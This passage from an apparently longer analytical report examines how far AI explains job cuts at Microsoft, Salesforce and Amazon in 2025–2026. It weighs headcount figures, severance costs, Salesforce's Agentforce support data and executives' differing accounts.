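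Smith and Althoff could both have been telling the truth, since AI could have saved a lot of money in call centres while most of the 15,000 people lost their jobs for other reasons. Each also had an audience to consider, as Althoff was showing employees how well Microsoft's own products worked, while Smith was asking the public to welcome a technology that many people feared would take their jobs. Neither said how many jobs AI had made unnecessary, so it is impossible to say how minor a factor it was.

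### How headcount stayed flat

Nadella's statement that headcount was "relatively unchanged" can be checked against Microsoft's published figures. The 2024 figures below come from Statista's *Number of employees of the Microsoft Corporation*, and the later ones from the annual reports Microsoft published in 2025 and 2026.

| Full-time employees on 30 June | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 126,000 | 125,000 | 121,000 |
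| Other countries | 102,000 | 103,000 | 102,000 |
| Total | 228,000 | 228,000 | 223,000 |

Microsoft cut 15,000 jobs in 2025 but reported as many employees as before, partly because of when it counted them. It counted its staff on 30 June, two days before it sent out the July notices, so the total still included all 9,000 people who received them. The total probably also included many of the people notified in May, since 1,985 of them in Washington State alone were not due to leave until 12 July. Some of the July group may also have still been on the payroll, serving their sixty days' notice, when Nadella wrote his memo.

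Hiring explains the rest, and GeekWire also attributes the flat headcount to it. In the year to June 2026, Microsoft laid off about 11,000 people, counting the 9,000 in the July cut and the 1,985 in Washington, but its headcount fell by only about 5,000. It must therefore have hired about 6,000 more people than it lost through resignations, retirements and other departures.

Its total hiring was probably much larger. If 5% of employees had resigned or retired during the year, for example, about 11,000 people would have left that way, and Microsoft would have needed about 17,000 new employees to end at 223,000. (This is only a rough guide, since Microsoft rounds its headcount to the nearest thousand and the size of the July cut is itself approximate.)

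Moving people whose jobs are cut into other jobs at the company also keeps headcount up. Coleman wrote in her July 2026 memo that Microsoft had moved more than 4,000 employees into new roles over the previous year.

The annual reports also divide staff by type of work, which gives some idea of where the job losses lasted. Between June 2025 and June 2026, product research and development shrank from 80,000 people to 77,000, sales and marketing from 44,000 to 43,000, and administration from 15,000 to 14,000. Operations, which includes product support, consulting and data centres, stayed at 89,000.

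The fall in research and development could mean that AI let Microsoft build its software with fewer engineers, but closing game studios would also reduce the number, since their developers presumably belong to the same category. The fall in sales and marketing is surprisingly small, because sales was one of the divisions that Microsoft named in July 2025. Either few of the 9,000 jobs were in that category or Microsoft refilled many of them, perhaps with people who had different skills. Product support shows no sign of large job losses to AI, but growth in the data centres could be hiding them.

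Microsoft (2026) reported revenue of $90.0 billion for the quarter to June 2026, 18% more than a year earlier, with about 2% fewer employees, so revenue per employee rose by about a fifth. Some of that rise may reflect people getting more done with AI. But Microsoft also rents out computing power, and an extra data centre brings in a lot of revenue for each person who works there, so the ratio would have risen even if nobody had become more productive.

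### Buyouts and another layoff in 2026

Microsoft has continued to reduce its staff in 2026, partly by paying people to leave. In April it announced its first voluntary retirement programme, open to American employees at senior director level or below whose age and years of service added up to at least 70. Tech Newsday's *Microsoft offers early retirement to 7% of U.S. workforce* (2026) describes it as a one-time offer, and Hiru News (2026) reports that about 9,000 people were eligible. According to Herrera, Coleman said at the time that Microsoft was making the offer because it wanted to move faster and simplify its operations. More than 30% of those eligible accepted, which would be at least 2,700 people.

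Microsoft then cut about 4,800 jobs on 6 July, or 2.1% of its workforce, mostly in Xbox and in the business that sells to companies. Fortune's *‘Our business today is not healthy’* (2026) reports that 1,600 of them were in Xbox. Asha Sharma, who had succeeded Spencer, told her staff that the division would shrink by about 3,200 people over the financial year, including those 1,600. Four studios would also leave Xbox for new management, according to her memo in CGMagazine's *Microsoft Lays Off 4,800 Employees Today, 1,600 Are From XBOX*.

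Microsoft was again trying to remove management layers, the reason Spencer had given his staff a year earlier. Redmond Channel Partner (2026) reports that Xbox aimed for at most five layers, or three where possible, and wanted to halve its spending on outside suppliers.

Coleman's memo that day was more explicit about AI than anything Microsoft had told its staff in July 2025. She denied that AI was replacing the roles, but wrote that it could now automate some everyday tasks. She said the company had to change because its customers and their needs were changing, and that its commercial business was placing more engineers alongside customers to help them adopt its technology. If she was right, the cuts were not replacement, but they could still be reallocation, and her description of the commercial business sounds much like that. She also warned that other parts of Microsoft would need to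 make similar changes.

NDTV (2026) nonetheless called the layoff part of a "wave" and linked it to Microsoft's spending on AI and its use of AI to become more efficient. Investors were also putting pressure on the company because its shares had fallen nearly 23% in the first half of the year.

On 26 October, Microsoft offered buyouts to about 60,000 employees, or 27% of its staff, including senior leaders up to vice-president. Herrera reports that US employees would get at least eight weeks' pay, and that employees in the US, the UK, Canada and India had until the first week of December to accept. John (2026) reports in *Microsoft’s 60,000-person buyout offer hints at a future with fewer workers* that Microsoft's stated aim was to have "the right talent in the right places" and not to cut headcount. The outside economists John consulted largely agreed.

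The number who leave will probably be far below 60,000. When Herrera asked how many people Microsoft expected to accept, a spokesperson pointed to similar programmes at other technology companies, where 3% to 5% accepted. At Microsoft that would be 1,800 to 3,000 people, leaving on 31 December. A much higher share accepted the spring programme, but it targeted long-serving employees, some of whom were probably close to retiring.

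## Salesforce: customer support reduced from 9,000 people to about 5,000

Marc Benioff, the co-founder and chief executive of Salesforce, brought up AI himself when discussing job cuts, whereas Microsoft's executives had left it out or played down its role. On *The Logan Bartlett Show*, a podcast released on 29 August 2025, he said he had cut his customer support staff from 9,000 people to about 5,000 "because I need less heads" (Burleigh, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says his company has cut 4,000 customer service*). He said that customers would have dealt with people a year earlier, but that AI agents now handled half of the conversations.

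Benioff claimed that AI had replaced the support workers. Outlook Business' *AI Agents Replaced 4,000 Customer Support Jobs at Salesforce* reports that the reduction took eight months. Benioff didn't say how the 4,000 people had left, but many outlets assumed that Salesforce had dismissed them. Computing's *Salesforce confirms 4,000 job cuts as AI takes over customer support*, for example, refers to "sweeping layoffs".

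### How many people Salesforce laid off

Within days, a Salesforce spokesperson gave Burleigh a milder account. The spokesperson said that Agentforce, the AI agent product that Salesforce sells and also uses itself, had reduced the number of support cases, so the company no longer needed to "actively backfill support engineer roles" (replace support staff who left). Salesforce had also moved "hundreds" of employees into sales, professional services and customer success (the team that helps clients get more out of the software), the spokesperson said.

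By February 2026, the company was denying the layoffs. "Salesforce did not lay off 4,000 employees," a spokesperson says in *Salesforce disputes reports it cut 4,000 roles over AI* (Bacudo, 2026). The company said it had restructured parts of customer support over several months by redeploying people, leaving some posts empty and relying on natural attrition (people resigning or retiring).

The available layoff notices are consistent with that denial. Layoff Tracker, a website that collects such notices, lists three from Salesforce in 2025, covering 508 people. San Francisco lost 153 jobs in April and 262 in November, and Seattle and Bellevue in Washington State lost 93 in November. Salesforce Ben, a news site about the company, reports at least 30 more job cuts in Ireland.

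Most of these people probably weren't among Benioff's 4,000. Salesforce notified the November group in early September, after the podcast, so they were still on the payroll when he spoke. They also didn't all work in support. The Daily Herald's *Automation comes for tech jobs in the world capital of AI* describes only one of the 262 in San Francisco, a software engineer.

Salesforce had also made a larger cut at the start of the year. In February, Fortune (2025) reported, citing an unnamed source, that the company was cutting more than 1,000 roles while hiring people to sell its new AI products. Those affected could apply for other jobs at Salesforce. Outlook Business later said AI had replaced these workers, but Fortune couldn't establish which divisions they worked in, and cutting some jobs while hiring people to sell AI seems more like reallocation.

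Even if all of those 1,000 people had worked in support and then left the company, they would account for only a quarter of the 4,000. VentureBeat reported in July 2025 that Salesforce had redeployed 500 support engineers. Subtracting both groups from the 4,000 leaves about 2,500 people who would have had to leave voluntarily. That is 28% of the original 9,000 in eight months, or about 42% a year.

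Turnover in support work is often high, so this many resignations is possible, but it is a lot. Some of the reduction may have come from layoffs abroad, which US notices don't cover, or from ending contracts with outside firms, if Benioff's 9,000 included their staff. Salesforce's statements don't give a number for any of these, or for how many support employees it dismissed.

Some later articles instead overstated how many people Salesforce had redeployed. The Tech Outlook writes that the company "redeployed around 4,000 experienced staff", but Salesforce has claimed only to have moved hundreds. Support had about 4,000 fewer people, and several hundred of those who had left it still worked for Salesforce.

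### How Agentforce handles a support request

Salesforce put Agentforce on its own help site in October 2024. Customers who log in can type a question to it or ask for a person. Agentforce searches the company's help material, which VentureBeat puts at 740,000 pieces of content, and picks out the passages that seem most relevant. It sends them to a language model made by OpenAI, which writes an answer based on them. This technique, called retrieval-augmented generation, lets a model answer questions about documents that were not in its training data.

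The quality of Agentforce's answers depends heavily on the search. When one customer asked about a recent software update, Agentforce referred to release notes from 2018, according to Salesforce's *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team*. The help site also had many overlapping articles on topics such as password resets, and Agentforce struggled to choose between them. Salesforce merged or corrected articles and deleted those nobody had used for a year.

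In mid-2025 Agentforce mainly told customers how to fix a problem. Salesforce still hoped to have it carry out the fix itself.

Agentforce passes a conversation to a support engineer when the customer asks for one, swears or shows frustration in some other way. The engineer receives the conversation so far, so the customer doesn't have to start again. Early on, the software sometimes misread these signals, taking mentions of "live chat", a Salesforce product, as requests for a person.

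Benioff, quoted in Computing, compared the hand-off to a self-driving Tesla that tells the driver to take over when it detects a situation it can't interpret. But most of the triggers Salesforce describes are things the customer does. If Agentforce gives a wrong answer that sounds right, none of the triggers would bring in a person until the customer notices the error.

At first the AI agent handed only 1% of conversations to a person, and the team celebrated until they read the transcripts. Bernard Slowey, who led the project, told VentureBeat that customers had wanted a person while the agent "kept trying" and got in the way. The team made it easier to reach someone, and the rate rose to about 5% (Salesforce gives 4% elsewhere). A low hand-off rate is therefore poor evidence that the AI has solved customers' problems, because it can also mean that they are stuck.

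Salesforce also publishes the share of questions that Agentforce resolves. In July 2025 this was 84%, according to VentureBeat. Another 5% of conversations went to a person, and the remaining 11% were neither resolved nor handed over. Some of those customers presumably gave up. When Agentforce had been in use for about a year, Salesforce reported that it had handled 2.6 million conversations and was resolving 63% of questions. The company doesn't explain the drop. Customers may have started bringing harder questions, or Salesforce may have adopted a stricter definition of "resolved".

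### Whether AI took over half the work

Benioff's main evidence was that AI agents and people had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with "nearly identical" satisfaction scores (Mitchell, 2025, *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps*). He called the similarity "stunning" (ITPro, *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff says the company has cut 4,000 customer support*).

The scores suggest that the AI handled the questions it got acceptably, but they don't show that it is as good as a person at the same task. Customers chose whether to use Agentforce, and those with complicated problems could go straight to a support engineer. If the AI got the easier questions, equal scores may mean that it did somewhat worse on them than people would have.

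The reduction in staff looks reasonable if we assume that, without AI, customers would have started the same 3.0 million conversations and people would have handled them all. Each of the 9,000 support staff would then have had about 333 conversations. With AI handling half, 1.5 million remain for 5,000 people, or 300 each, which is 10% fewer.

The assumption is doubtful, however. Many people who type a question into a chat window would otherwise have searched the help articles, or given up. Tech Economy puts the help site's traffic at more than 60 million visits a year and the support team's workload at more than 2 million requests, so most visitors never contacted a person. If people had been due to handle 3.0 million conversations in the ten months since Agentforce started, that would be about 3.6 million a year, far more than 2 million. (A "request" and a "conversation" may not be quite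 the same thing.)

As a more direct measure, VentureBeat reported in July that Agentforce had reduced support cases by only 5%. If conversations with support staff fell by the same percentage, staff would have handled about 1.58 million conversations without AI, or 175 each.

| Assumption | Conversations per person with 9,000 staff, no AI | With 5,000 staff and AI | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| People would have handled all 3.0 million | 333 | 300 | 10% fewer |
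| AI reduced conversations with people by 5% | 175 | 300 | 71% more |

The truth is probably somewhere between the two. For the workload per person to stay the same, people would have needed to handle 2.7 million conversations without AI. That means about 1.2 million of Agentforce's 1.5 million conversations, or 80%, would have to be ones that a person would otherwise have had. Benioff implied that the share was close to 100% when he said that the "same interactions" were now split between AI and people. The 5% figure implies that it was very low, although Agentforce was growing quickly and may have had a larger effect by the end of August.

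The table also uses 5,000 as the team's size for the whole period, although people left gradually. If the number fell steadily from 9,000 to 5,000, the average was 7,000, and each person handled about 214 of the 1.5 million conversations.

All of these are small numbers for ten months' work. Even 333 conversations is fewer than two per working day. Either a typical case takes a support engineer several hours, or many of the 9,000 spent their time on something other than answering customers. Either way, the AI's half of the conversations is probably much less than half of the work, because it includes quick questions such as how to reset a password.

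Some Salesforce managers described a smaller effect that summer. Zachary Stauber, who helped launch Agentforce on the help site, said in *When AI Agents Join the Customer Support Team* that his "need for headcount has not diminished as the result of AI", though he no longer had to hire people for menial tasks. He was talking about his own hiring, so this doesn't contradict Benioff's total, but it is odd that Salesforce published it if AI had just made 4,000 support jobs unnecessary.

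AI very likely replaced some support work. Customers used the AI in large numbers, most of them didn't ask for a person afterwards, and Salesforce stopped refilling posts. It is much less clear that AI took over enough work to explain the full reduction of 4,000 jobs.

### Why costs fell by only 17%

Coverage of the podcast usually adds that Salesforce had cut its support costs by 17%. The number of support staff had fallen by 44%, so if pay made up most of the cost, one would expect a much larger saving.

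Part of the gap comes from timing. Benioff gave the 17% figure in an interview in early July, when AI and people had each handled about a million conversations. Kahn (2025) published it in *Salesforce CEO Marc Benioff on why AI agents won’t lead to mass* a month before the podcast. Burleigh repeated it in September, as did Shein (2025) in *Salesforce ‘Needs Less Heads,’ So It Cut 4,000 Jobs*. By then it appeared beside a headcount from the end of August.

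Costs also add up over a period, whereas headcount is measured on one day. Someone who leaves in June has already drawn half a year's pay. If support had lost 500 people a month from January, it would have had 6,000 left at the end of June but an average of 7,500 over the six months, 17% below 9,000. The match is partly luck, since there is no evidence that people left at an even pace, but it shows that both figures can be true.

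If timing is the whole explanation, the saving should have grown towards 44% after a full year with 5,000 staff. It would probably stop well short of that, because Salesforce also has to pay for Agentforce's computing and maintenance staff. It hired a conversation designer to make the replies sound warmer, and Stauber doubled the team that checks the quality of the AI's answers. The people who left may also have earned less than those who stayed, if they handled the simpler cases.

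Lower support costs don't necessarily mean that Salesforce spends less overall. When a support engineer moves to sales, their salary moves to the sales budget.

### What Benioff had said in July, and what he was selling

In the July interview, Benioff had disputed that AI would cause mass unemployment. "I think AI augments people, but I don't know if it necessarily replaces them," he told Kahn. He said Salesforce's AI was about 90% accurate when it could draw on the company's data, so a person had to stay involved. He asked where the robots were that would replace whole departments, and said that as head of a company of 75,000 people, he couldn't see how that would happen.

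Burleigh calls the podcast a "change of tune". Strictly speaking, the two positions are compatible, because a company can shrink one department without causing mass unemployment, and 5,000 people still worked in support. In July Benioff had said Salesforce wouldn't hire any more customer service agents that year, which fits the later account of posts being left unfilled.

But if the reduction took eight months, most of it had probably happened by the time Benioff spoke to Kahn. Kahn asked him directly whether support staff were moving to other roles or the workforce was shrinking. Benioff replied that he was "constantly moving people around" and didn't mention that support had lost thousands of people. So his emphasis changed more between July and August than the facts did.

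Benioff had a commercial reason to emphasise the reduction. Salesforce sells Agentforce to companies that want to spend less on customer support, and its own help site is its best demonstration of the product. In FastForward's *Benioff says AI replaced 4K customer service reps*, the analyst Holger Mueller asks, "How can they sell it if they don't use it internally?" When analysts pressed Benioff about the 4,000 jobs on an earnings call in early September, he replied with something close to a sales pitch, saying that Salesforce had the opportunity to reduce "everybody's support cost", according to Mitchell.

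Salesforce also faced pressure from investors. FastForward points out that Starboard Value, an investment firm that buys into companies and pushes for changes, had recently taken a large stake in Salesforce, whose shares had fallen more than 20% that year. Such investors often want lower costs, so they would welcome a smaller support team whatever the cause. Benioff said "definitely not" when asked on the podcast whether AI agents were ultimately about cutting costs.

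None of this shows that Benioff invented the reduction. Mitchell reports that one former employee accused him of lying and wrote on LinkedIn that the company's AI was "not ready for primetime", but the company has never disputed that support shrank. Benioff's commercial interest matters more when judging his explanation, because attributing the reduction to AI helps sell Agentforce, and attributing it to unreplaced resignations would not. In its annual report, Salesforce (2026) put Agentforce's annual recurring revenue at $800 million in January 2026, up 169% in a year.

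### Whether Salesforce regretted it

By early 2026 a different story was circulating, in which Salesforce had dismissed 4,000 people, found that its AI didn't work and regretted the decision. An article titled *Salesforce regrets firing 4000 experienced staff and replacing them with AI* drew 124 comments on the technology forum Hacker News, where some readers doubted the story.

The story seems to have grown out of a report about Agentforce. Holmes and McLaughlin write in *Salesforce Executives Say Trust in Large Language Models Has Declined* that executives tell customers the product sometimes works better when it relies less on language models. Telecomlive's *After laying off 4,000 employees and automating with AI agents, Salesforce executives* repeats the report's best-known quotation, from Sanjna Parulekar, a senior vice president of product marketing: "All of us were more confident about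 large language models a year ago."

Bacudo describes one of the problems behind such remarks. Vivint, a home security company, had told Agentforce to send customers a satisfaction survey after every conversation, but sometimes it didn't. Salesforce and Vivint then replaced the language model for that step with what Salesforce calls a "deterministic trigger", a rule that always sends the survey when a particular event occurs.

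This was a change of emphasis. In mid-2025 Slowey's team had been removing strict rules from the help site. Their rule against discussing competitors had stopped Agentforce from explaining how to connect Salesforce with Microsoft Teams. The team replaced it with a general instruction to act in Salesforce's best interest, and Slowey told VentureBeat that they needed to "let the LLM be an LLM". A few months later, executives were recommending fixed rules for steps that must never fail. Both approaches can be right, because answering an unfamiliar question requires flexibility that sending a survey doesn't.

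Parulekar's remark was about language models, however, and she said nothing about having too few support staff. Salesforce told The Tech Outlook that she had been discussing customers who were moving from experiments to everyday use, and that it had not lost confidence in the technology. Its spokesperson told Bacudo that the company had not reconsidered "workforce decisions due to operational or reliability issues". Salesforce had a strong incentive to say this, but there is no sign of a drive to hire support staff again, which would be the obvious evidence against it. Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had replaced 700 customer service workers with AI, started hiring people again within a year, as Salesforce points out in its account of its own changes.

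The same spokesperson went further and said that Salesforce "did not replace 4,000 roles with AI". That is hard to reconcile with Benioff's statement that he needed fewer people because AI agents handled half of the conversations, or with the company's statement in September 2025 that it no longer filled posts because of Agentforce. If a company leaves a post empty because AI does the work of the person who resigned, AI has replaced the role even though nobody was laid off. The company's 2025 account is more believable on this point because its 2026 statement was a reply to criticism.

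### Further cuts and new jobs in 2026

Salesforce has continued to lay people off in 2026, in much smaller numbers. Layoff Tracker lists a notice in March for 51 people in California and another in June for 86. According to *Salesforce lays off more employees in new round of cuts* (Sunil, 2026), the June round affected teams working on Agentforce itself and on the company's marketing and data-integration software. In August the company announced 133 more cuts, 74 in San Francisco and 59 in Washington State. The three rounds total 270 jobs.

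The August filings don't mention AI (Stan, 2026, *Salesforce cuts 133 more jobs in its third 2026 round*). Many of the jobs cut in Washington belonged to software and technical-support engineers, but a vice president of sustainability was also on the list. Salesforce hasn't said whether automation played a part.

Salesforce cut more jobs in November. Kanchwala reports in *To Say I'm Gutted Is An Understatement* that a senior manager in the IT department and several of her team lost their jobs, and that Salesforce hadn't disclosed how many people were affected.

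Meanwhile, the company has been hiring people to sell and install its AI. It says it is adding thousands of roles in sales and professional services, including "forward deployed engineers", who work with customers to build AI agents. Some of these engineers came from the support team, so the company was reallocating staff alongside whatever replacement took place in support.

Benioff said he had kept the number of software engineers "mostly flat", at about 15,000, because they had become so much more productive, according to ITPro. In June 2026 he said that Salesforce wouldn't add any engineers the following year either. Tech Times' *Salesforce Will Not Hire More Software Engineers Next Year* (2026) reports that he attributed this to a 30% rise in productivity, and gives the example of a software migration that took 13 days instead of 231 with Claude Code, a programming tool made by the AI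 company Anthropic. AI may be reducing the number of engineering jobs here without layoffs, by leading Salesforce not to hire engineers it would otherwise have hired.

Salesforce as a whole has more employees than before it reduced its support staff. It had just over 76,400 in January 2025, according to Outlook Business, and roughly 80,000 in August 2026, according to Stan. Some of that growth came from buying Informatica, a data-management company, in a deal completed in the quarter to January 2026.

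The Informatica purchase also raised Salesforce's reported sales growth. Salesforce (2026) reported revenue of $11.3 billion for the quarter to July 2026, up 11% from a year earlier, but $456 million of it came from Informatica. Without that, revenue grew by about 6%. This slower growth gives the company a reason to control staff costs even where AI isn't doing anyone's job.

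## Amazon: 14,000 corporate jobs and three different accounts of why

On 28 October 2025, Amazon announced that it would cut about 14,000 corporate jobs. That year, its executives gave three different accounts of how AI related to the size of its workforce. In June, the chief executive, Andy Jassy, told staff that efficiency gains from AI would shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years. Beth Galetti, the head of human resources, cited AI in the October memo announcing the cut, but as a reason for Amazon to move faster. Two days later, Jassy told investors that the cut was about culture and not, for the moment, about AI.

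### Jassy's forecast in June

Jassy emailed his memo to employees on 17 June. Fortune (2025) opened its report that day with his forecast of a smaller workforce, but most of the memo is about products, such as the voice assistant Alexa+, tools for sellers and advertisers, and Amazon's own AI chips. One short paragraph near the end covers jobs. Jassy wrote that Amazon would need fewer people in some existing jobs and more in other kinds of work. He said the net effect was hard to know, but he expected efficiency gains from AI to reduce the total corporate workforce "in the next few years".

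He gave no number, and the forecast depended on software that mostly didn't exist yet. Amazon had built or was building more than 1,000 generative AI services and applications, which he called a small fraction of what it would eventually have. He wrote of AI agents in general that many "have yet to be built". Amazon would build new ones for every business unit and for "G&A areas", or general and administrative work such as finance and human resources. The internal uses he could already point to were mostly outside administrative work: deciding where to keep stock, forecasting demand, making warehouse robots more efficient, and answering customers through a rebuilt chatbot.

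Jassy also connected AI with his older aim of running Amazon like "the world's largest start-up", with lean teams that decide quickly. He wrote that AI would be "a substantial catalyst" for this, and he asked employees to work out how to get more done with "scrappier teams". He was therefore already linking AI to the company's culture four months before he told investors that the cut was about culture and not AI.

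Jassy sounded more reassuring on the earnings call of 31 July. He still expected AI to change the way Amazon worked "very substantially", but promised that it would make employees' jobs more enjoyable (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Andy Jassy says Amazon has chosen to 'embrace' AI*).

### The Reuters report and Galetti's memo

On 27 October, Reuters reported that Amazon planned to cut as many as 30,000 corporate jobs, starting the next day, citing three people familiar with the matter (carried in Cyprus Mail, 2025). They said Amazon wanted to reduce expenses and make up for hiring too many people during the pandemic. Amazon declined to comment.

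Galetti's memo the next day gave less than half that number, "approximately 14,000 roles". News reports put this at 4% of Amazon's corporate workforce, but the percentage is rough because, according to GeekWire, Amazon last published the size of that workforce in early 2023, when it was around 350,000. The cut was 0.9% of Amazon's total workforce at the end of September 2025, which was about 1.58 million people including warehouse and delivery staff.

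Galetti described the 14,000 as the overall reduction after cuts in some areas and hiring in others, so Amazon may have cut more than 14,000 jobs. She offered most affected employees 90 days to look for another job at Amazon, and said recruiters would give them priority over outside candidates.

She gave her reasons near the start of the memo, which Amazon published on its website, and AI isn't among them. She wrote that the cuts continued work Jassy had begun the year before, by "further reducing bureaucracy, removing layers, and shifting resources" towards "our biggest bets" and whatever mattered most to customers. Jassy began removing layers before he made his forecast about AI. CIO Dive notes that he had ordered the business to reduce its management layers nearly a year before the layoffs.

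Galetti brings up AI further down, when she answers a question she expected from staff about why Amazon was cutting jobs while it was doing well. She called the current generation of AI the most transformative technology since the Internet and wrote that it was letting companies "innovate much faster than ever before", so Amazon had to be "organized more leanly, with fewer layers and more ownership". Amazon uses "ownership" to mean that employees have the authority to make decisions themselves.

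Galetti argued that AI speeds up business in general, and that a company with many layers of management will be too slow to keep up. She did not write that AI was doing anybody's work, and Amazon could have removed the same layers for her reason without using any AI in its own offices.

In one sentence of the memo, Galetti came closer to Jassy's forecast. She wrote that in 2026, "as Andy talked about earlier this year", Amazon expected to keep hiring in key areas while finding more places to remove layers and "realize efficiency gains". Jassy had used "efficiency gains" in June to describe what AI would bring. Galetti may have been hinting at AI-related cuts to come, but her sentence doesn't mention AI, and it doesn't explain the 14,000 job cuts because it is about the following year.

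Some outlets treated the paragraph on AI as the official reason for the layoffs, as in CRN's headline *Amazon Confirms 14,000 Layoffs; Says ‘AI’ Innovation Reason For ‘Reducing Roles’*. According to Axios' *Seattle braces as Amazon cuts 2,300 jobs locally* (2025), Galetti viewed the cuts as both a response to automation and AI and an attempt to reduce bureaucracy. Bloomberg Government's *Amazon to Cut 14,000 Jobs as Jassy Looks to Ease Bureaucracy* (2025) was more careful, accurately placing the cut "just months after" Jassy's warning about AI but leaving open whether the two were connected. GeekWire focused on the phrase about the biggest bets and inferred that Amazon had chosen which jobs to cut based on whether teams and roles fitted its direction.

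### Jassy's answer on the earnings call

Jassy gave his own explanation on 30 October, when Mark Mahaney, an analyst at the investment bank Evercore ISI, asked whether AI was making Amazon efficient enough to keep its headcount roughly flat for the foreseeable future. According to Amazon's *AMZN Earnings Call Transcript* (2025), Jassy replied that the announcement was "not really financially driven" and "not even really AI-driven, not right now, at least". He said the reason was culture.

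He used "culture" mostly to mean structure. He said Amazon had grown very fast for several years and ended up with many more people and layers. That can weaken the authority of the employees "who are doing the actual work" without the company noticing, and slow the company down. He was thinking particularly of what Amazon calls "two-way door" decisions, which are easy to reverse and which front-line staff should therefore make quickly.

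Jassy was complaining about the number of layers at Amazon and said nothing against the people in them. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *CEO Andy Jassy says Amazon’s 14,000 layoffs weren’t about cutting costs*, wrongly sums this up as "a mismatched cultural fit", which implies that the people who lost their jobs hadn't suited the company.

He then came back to AI without naming it. Given "the technology transformation happening right now", he said, it had perhaps never mattered so much to be lean, flat and fast, which was the argument Galetti had made two days earlier. He never answered Mahaney's question about future headcount.

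Jassy had a commercial reason to give AI more credit than he did. Earlier on the same call he had promoted Amazon's AI products as a way to save labour. He said, for example, that customers had saved 700,000 hours of manual work that year, equal to a year's work by 335 developers, by using Transform, an AI agent that helps move old software to the cloud. Saying that AI had also made 14,000 of Amazon's own jobs unnecessary would have suited that sales pitch, much as the smaller support team suited Benioff's at Salesforce. This makes his denial somewhat more believable. But Axios' *Amazon CEO says layoffs aren't about AI* (2025) reports that the layoffs had set off fears of "a growing AI job apocalypse", and a company with so many customers and employees would want to calm those fears.

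### What the cut cost

Amazon's results for the quarter to September include $1.8 billion in estimated severance costs, which the company said were "primarily related to planned role eliminations". Without that charge and a $2.5 billion legal settlement with the Federal Trade Commission, operating income would have been $21.7 billion instead of $17.4 billion. Brian Olsavsky, the chief financial officer, said on the earnings call that most of the severance charge fell under technology and infrastructure, sales and marketing, and general and administrative expenses. That fits a cut in office jobs, since Amazon reports the cost of running its warehouses separately, under fulfilment.

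The quarter ended four weeks before Galetti's memo, so Amazon had presumably planned much of the cut by then. The size of the charge also suggests that Amazon was planning to cut more than 14,000 jobs. If the $1.8 billion covered only 14,000, it comes to about $129,000 per job. Amazon (2026) reported a further $730 million in severance the next quarter, which is only about $46,000 per job if it was for the 16,000 jobs cut in January 2026.

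The first charge may have covered part of the January round. Together the two charges average about $84,000 for each of the 30,000 jobs, and at that rate $1.8 billion would cover about 21,000 people. It is also possible that the people who left in October were more senior or had longer service, or that Amazon recorded some of the cost of the January round in its 2026 accounts.

We can't tell from the charge whether Jassy was right that the cut was "not really financially driven". Amazon pays severance once but saves the salaries every year afterwards, so a cut can reduce profit in the first year and still be meant to save money. Amazon was not in trouble, though, with sales up 13% on a year earlier.

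### Engineers and recruiters

Amazon's layoff notice to Washington State, its home state, covered 2,303 corporate employees, about 16% of the worldwide cut. Software development engineers were the largest group, with more than 600 of the jobs, or over a quarter, according to GeekWire. GeekWire also lists program managers, product managers, designers and "a significant number of recruiters and human resources staff". About 1,800 of the jobs were in Seattle, and 116 belonged to remote workers in the state, according to Axios. Bloomberg Government reports that the layoffs across the company reached logistics, payments, video games and cloud computing.

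The engineers' share was well below the 41% in Microsoft's May notice. As with Microsoft, the share doesn't show that Amazon singled out engineers, because they may well make up more than a quarter of its office staff in Washington.

Recruiters and human resources staff do the kind of administrative work for which Jassy had promised AI agents in June, but their job losses could have happened without AI. A company that plans to hire fewer people needs fewer recruiters whatever software it uses. Amazon had also made heavy cuts in human resources in January 2023, a few weeks after ChatGPT came out. Jassy wrote then that most of the just over 18,000 job cuts were in the stores business and human resources, and he blamed rapid hiring and an uncertain economy.

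The notice only partly supports the explanation about layers. GeekWire reports that Amazon cut senior and principal-level roles, and connects this with the aim of reducing bureaucracy. But these are grades, and a principal engineer may manage nobody. A cut aimed purely at layers would fall mainly on managers. The loss of more than 600 engineers suggests that Amazon was also ending some projects or putting fewer people on them. Galetti's phrase "shifting resources" covers those changes, but Jassy's talk of culture doesn't.

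### Whether all three accounts can be true

The three accounts don't contradict each other if read literally. Jassy's forecast in June was about the next few years, and in October he denied only that AI was driving the cut "right now". Galetti cited AI as a reason to move quickly and never claimed it had replaced anyone. Amazon could have had too many layers, decided that AI made slowness more dangerous, and still expected AI to reduce its workforce later.

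They do conflict if "AI-driven" has a broad meaning. Galetti cited AI to explain why a successful company was cutting jobs, and in that sense AI helped to drive the decision. Jassy's denial makes most sense if he was denying that AI had replaced workers, which Mahaney's question about efficiencies from AI had implied.

The evidence supports Jassy on replacement. Neither executive named any job that AI had taken over, and four months earlier Jassy had written that many of the agents he had in mind didn't exist yet. By his figure, Transform had saved all its customers together 335 years of developers' work, while Amazon cut more than 600 engineers in Washington alone. The comparison is rough, because Amazon used other AI tools internally. KUOW, a Seattle radio station, reports that some employees considered Amazon's rapid embrace of AI "more investor spectacle than substance", and one machine-learning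 engineer was circulating an open letter. Employees who object to the company's AI policy aren't neutral, but they would be well placed to notice if AI had taken over their colleagues' jobs.

Anticipation of AI's effects is more likely to have played a part. The managers who planned these cuts had recently read that Jassy expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce and wanted scrappier teams. It would be surprising if none of them considered this when choosing which posts to cut. AI could have influenced the cuts in this way even if Jassy believed it wasn't the reason, because they were made up of thousands of separate decisions.

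But Amazon had started to shrink before he made the forecast. A GeekWire analysis cited by KUOW found that its headcount in Washington fell between 2023 and 2024, for the first time in the company's history. Anticipation therefore probably enlarged a cut that Amazon would have made in some form anyway, though there is no good way to estimate by how much.

Reallocation has the best support, because it is the only one of the three that Amazon gave as a reason in writing. Galetti didn't say what the "biggest bets" were. Three months later, in Amazon's results for the last quarter of 2025, Jassy said the company planned to invest about $200 billion in 2026 because of great opportunities in AI, chips, robotics and satellites. AI was therefore one of the bets, but some of the money and posts may have gone to robotics or satellites, and that would not be reallocation in the sense used here.

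If Amazon was moving money from some teams to others, Jassy's claim that the cuts were "not really financially driven" is harder to accept than his remark about AI. The people who spoke to Reuters had also said that Amazon wanted to reduce its expenses. Perhaps Jassy meant only that Amazon could afford to keep the 14,000 people, which was true.

Amazon's chief executive told investors that AI had little to do with the cuts, so this doesn't look like AI washing, in which a company passes off ordinary cuts as an AI success.

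### Another 16,000 jobs in January 2026

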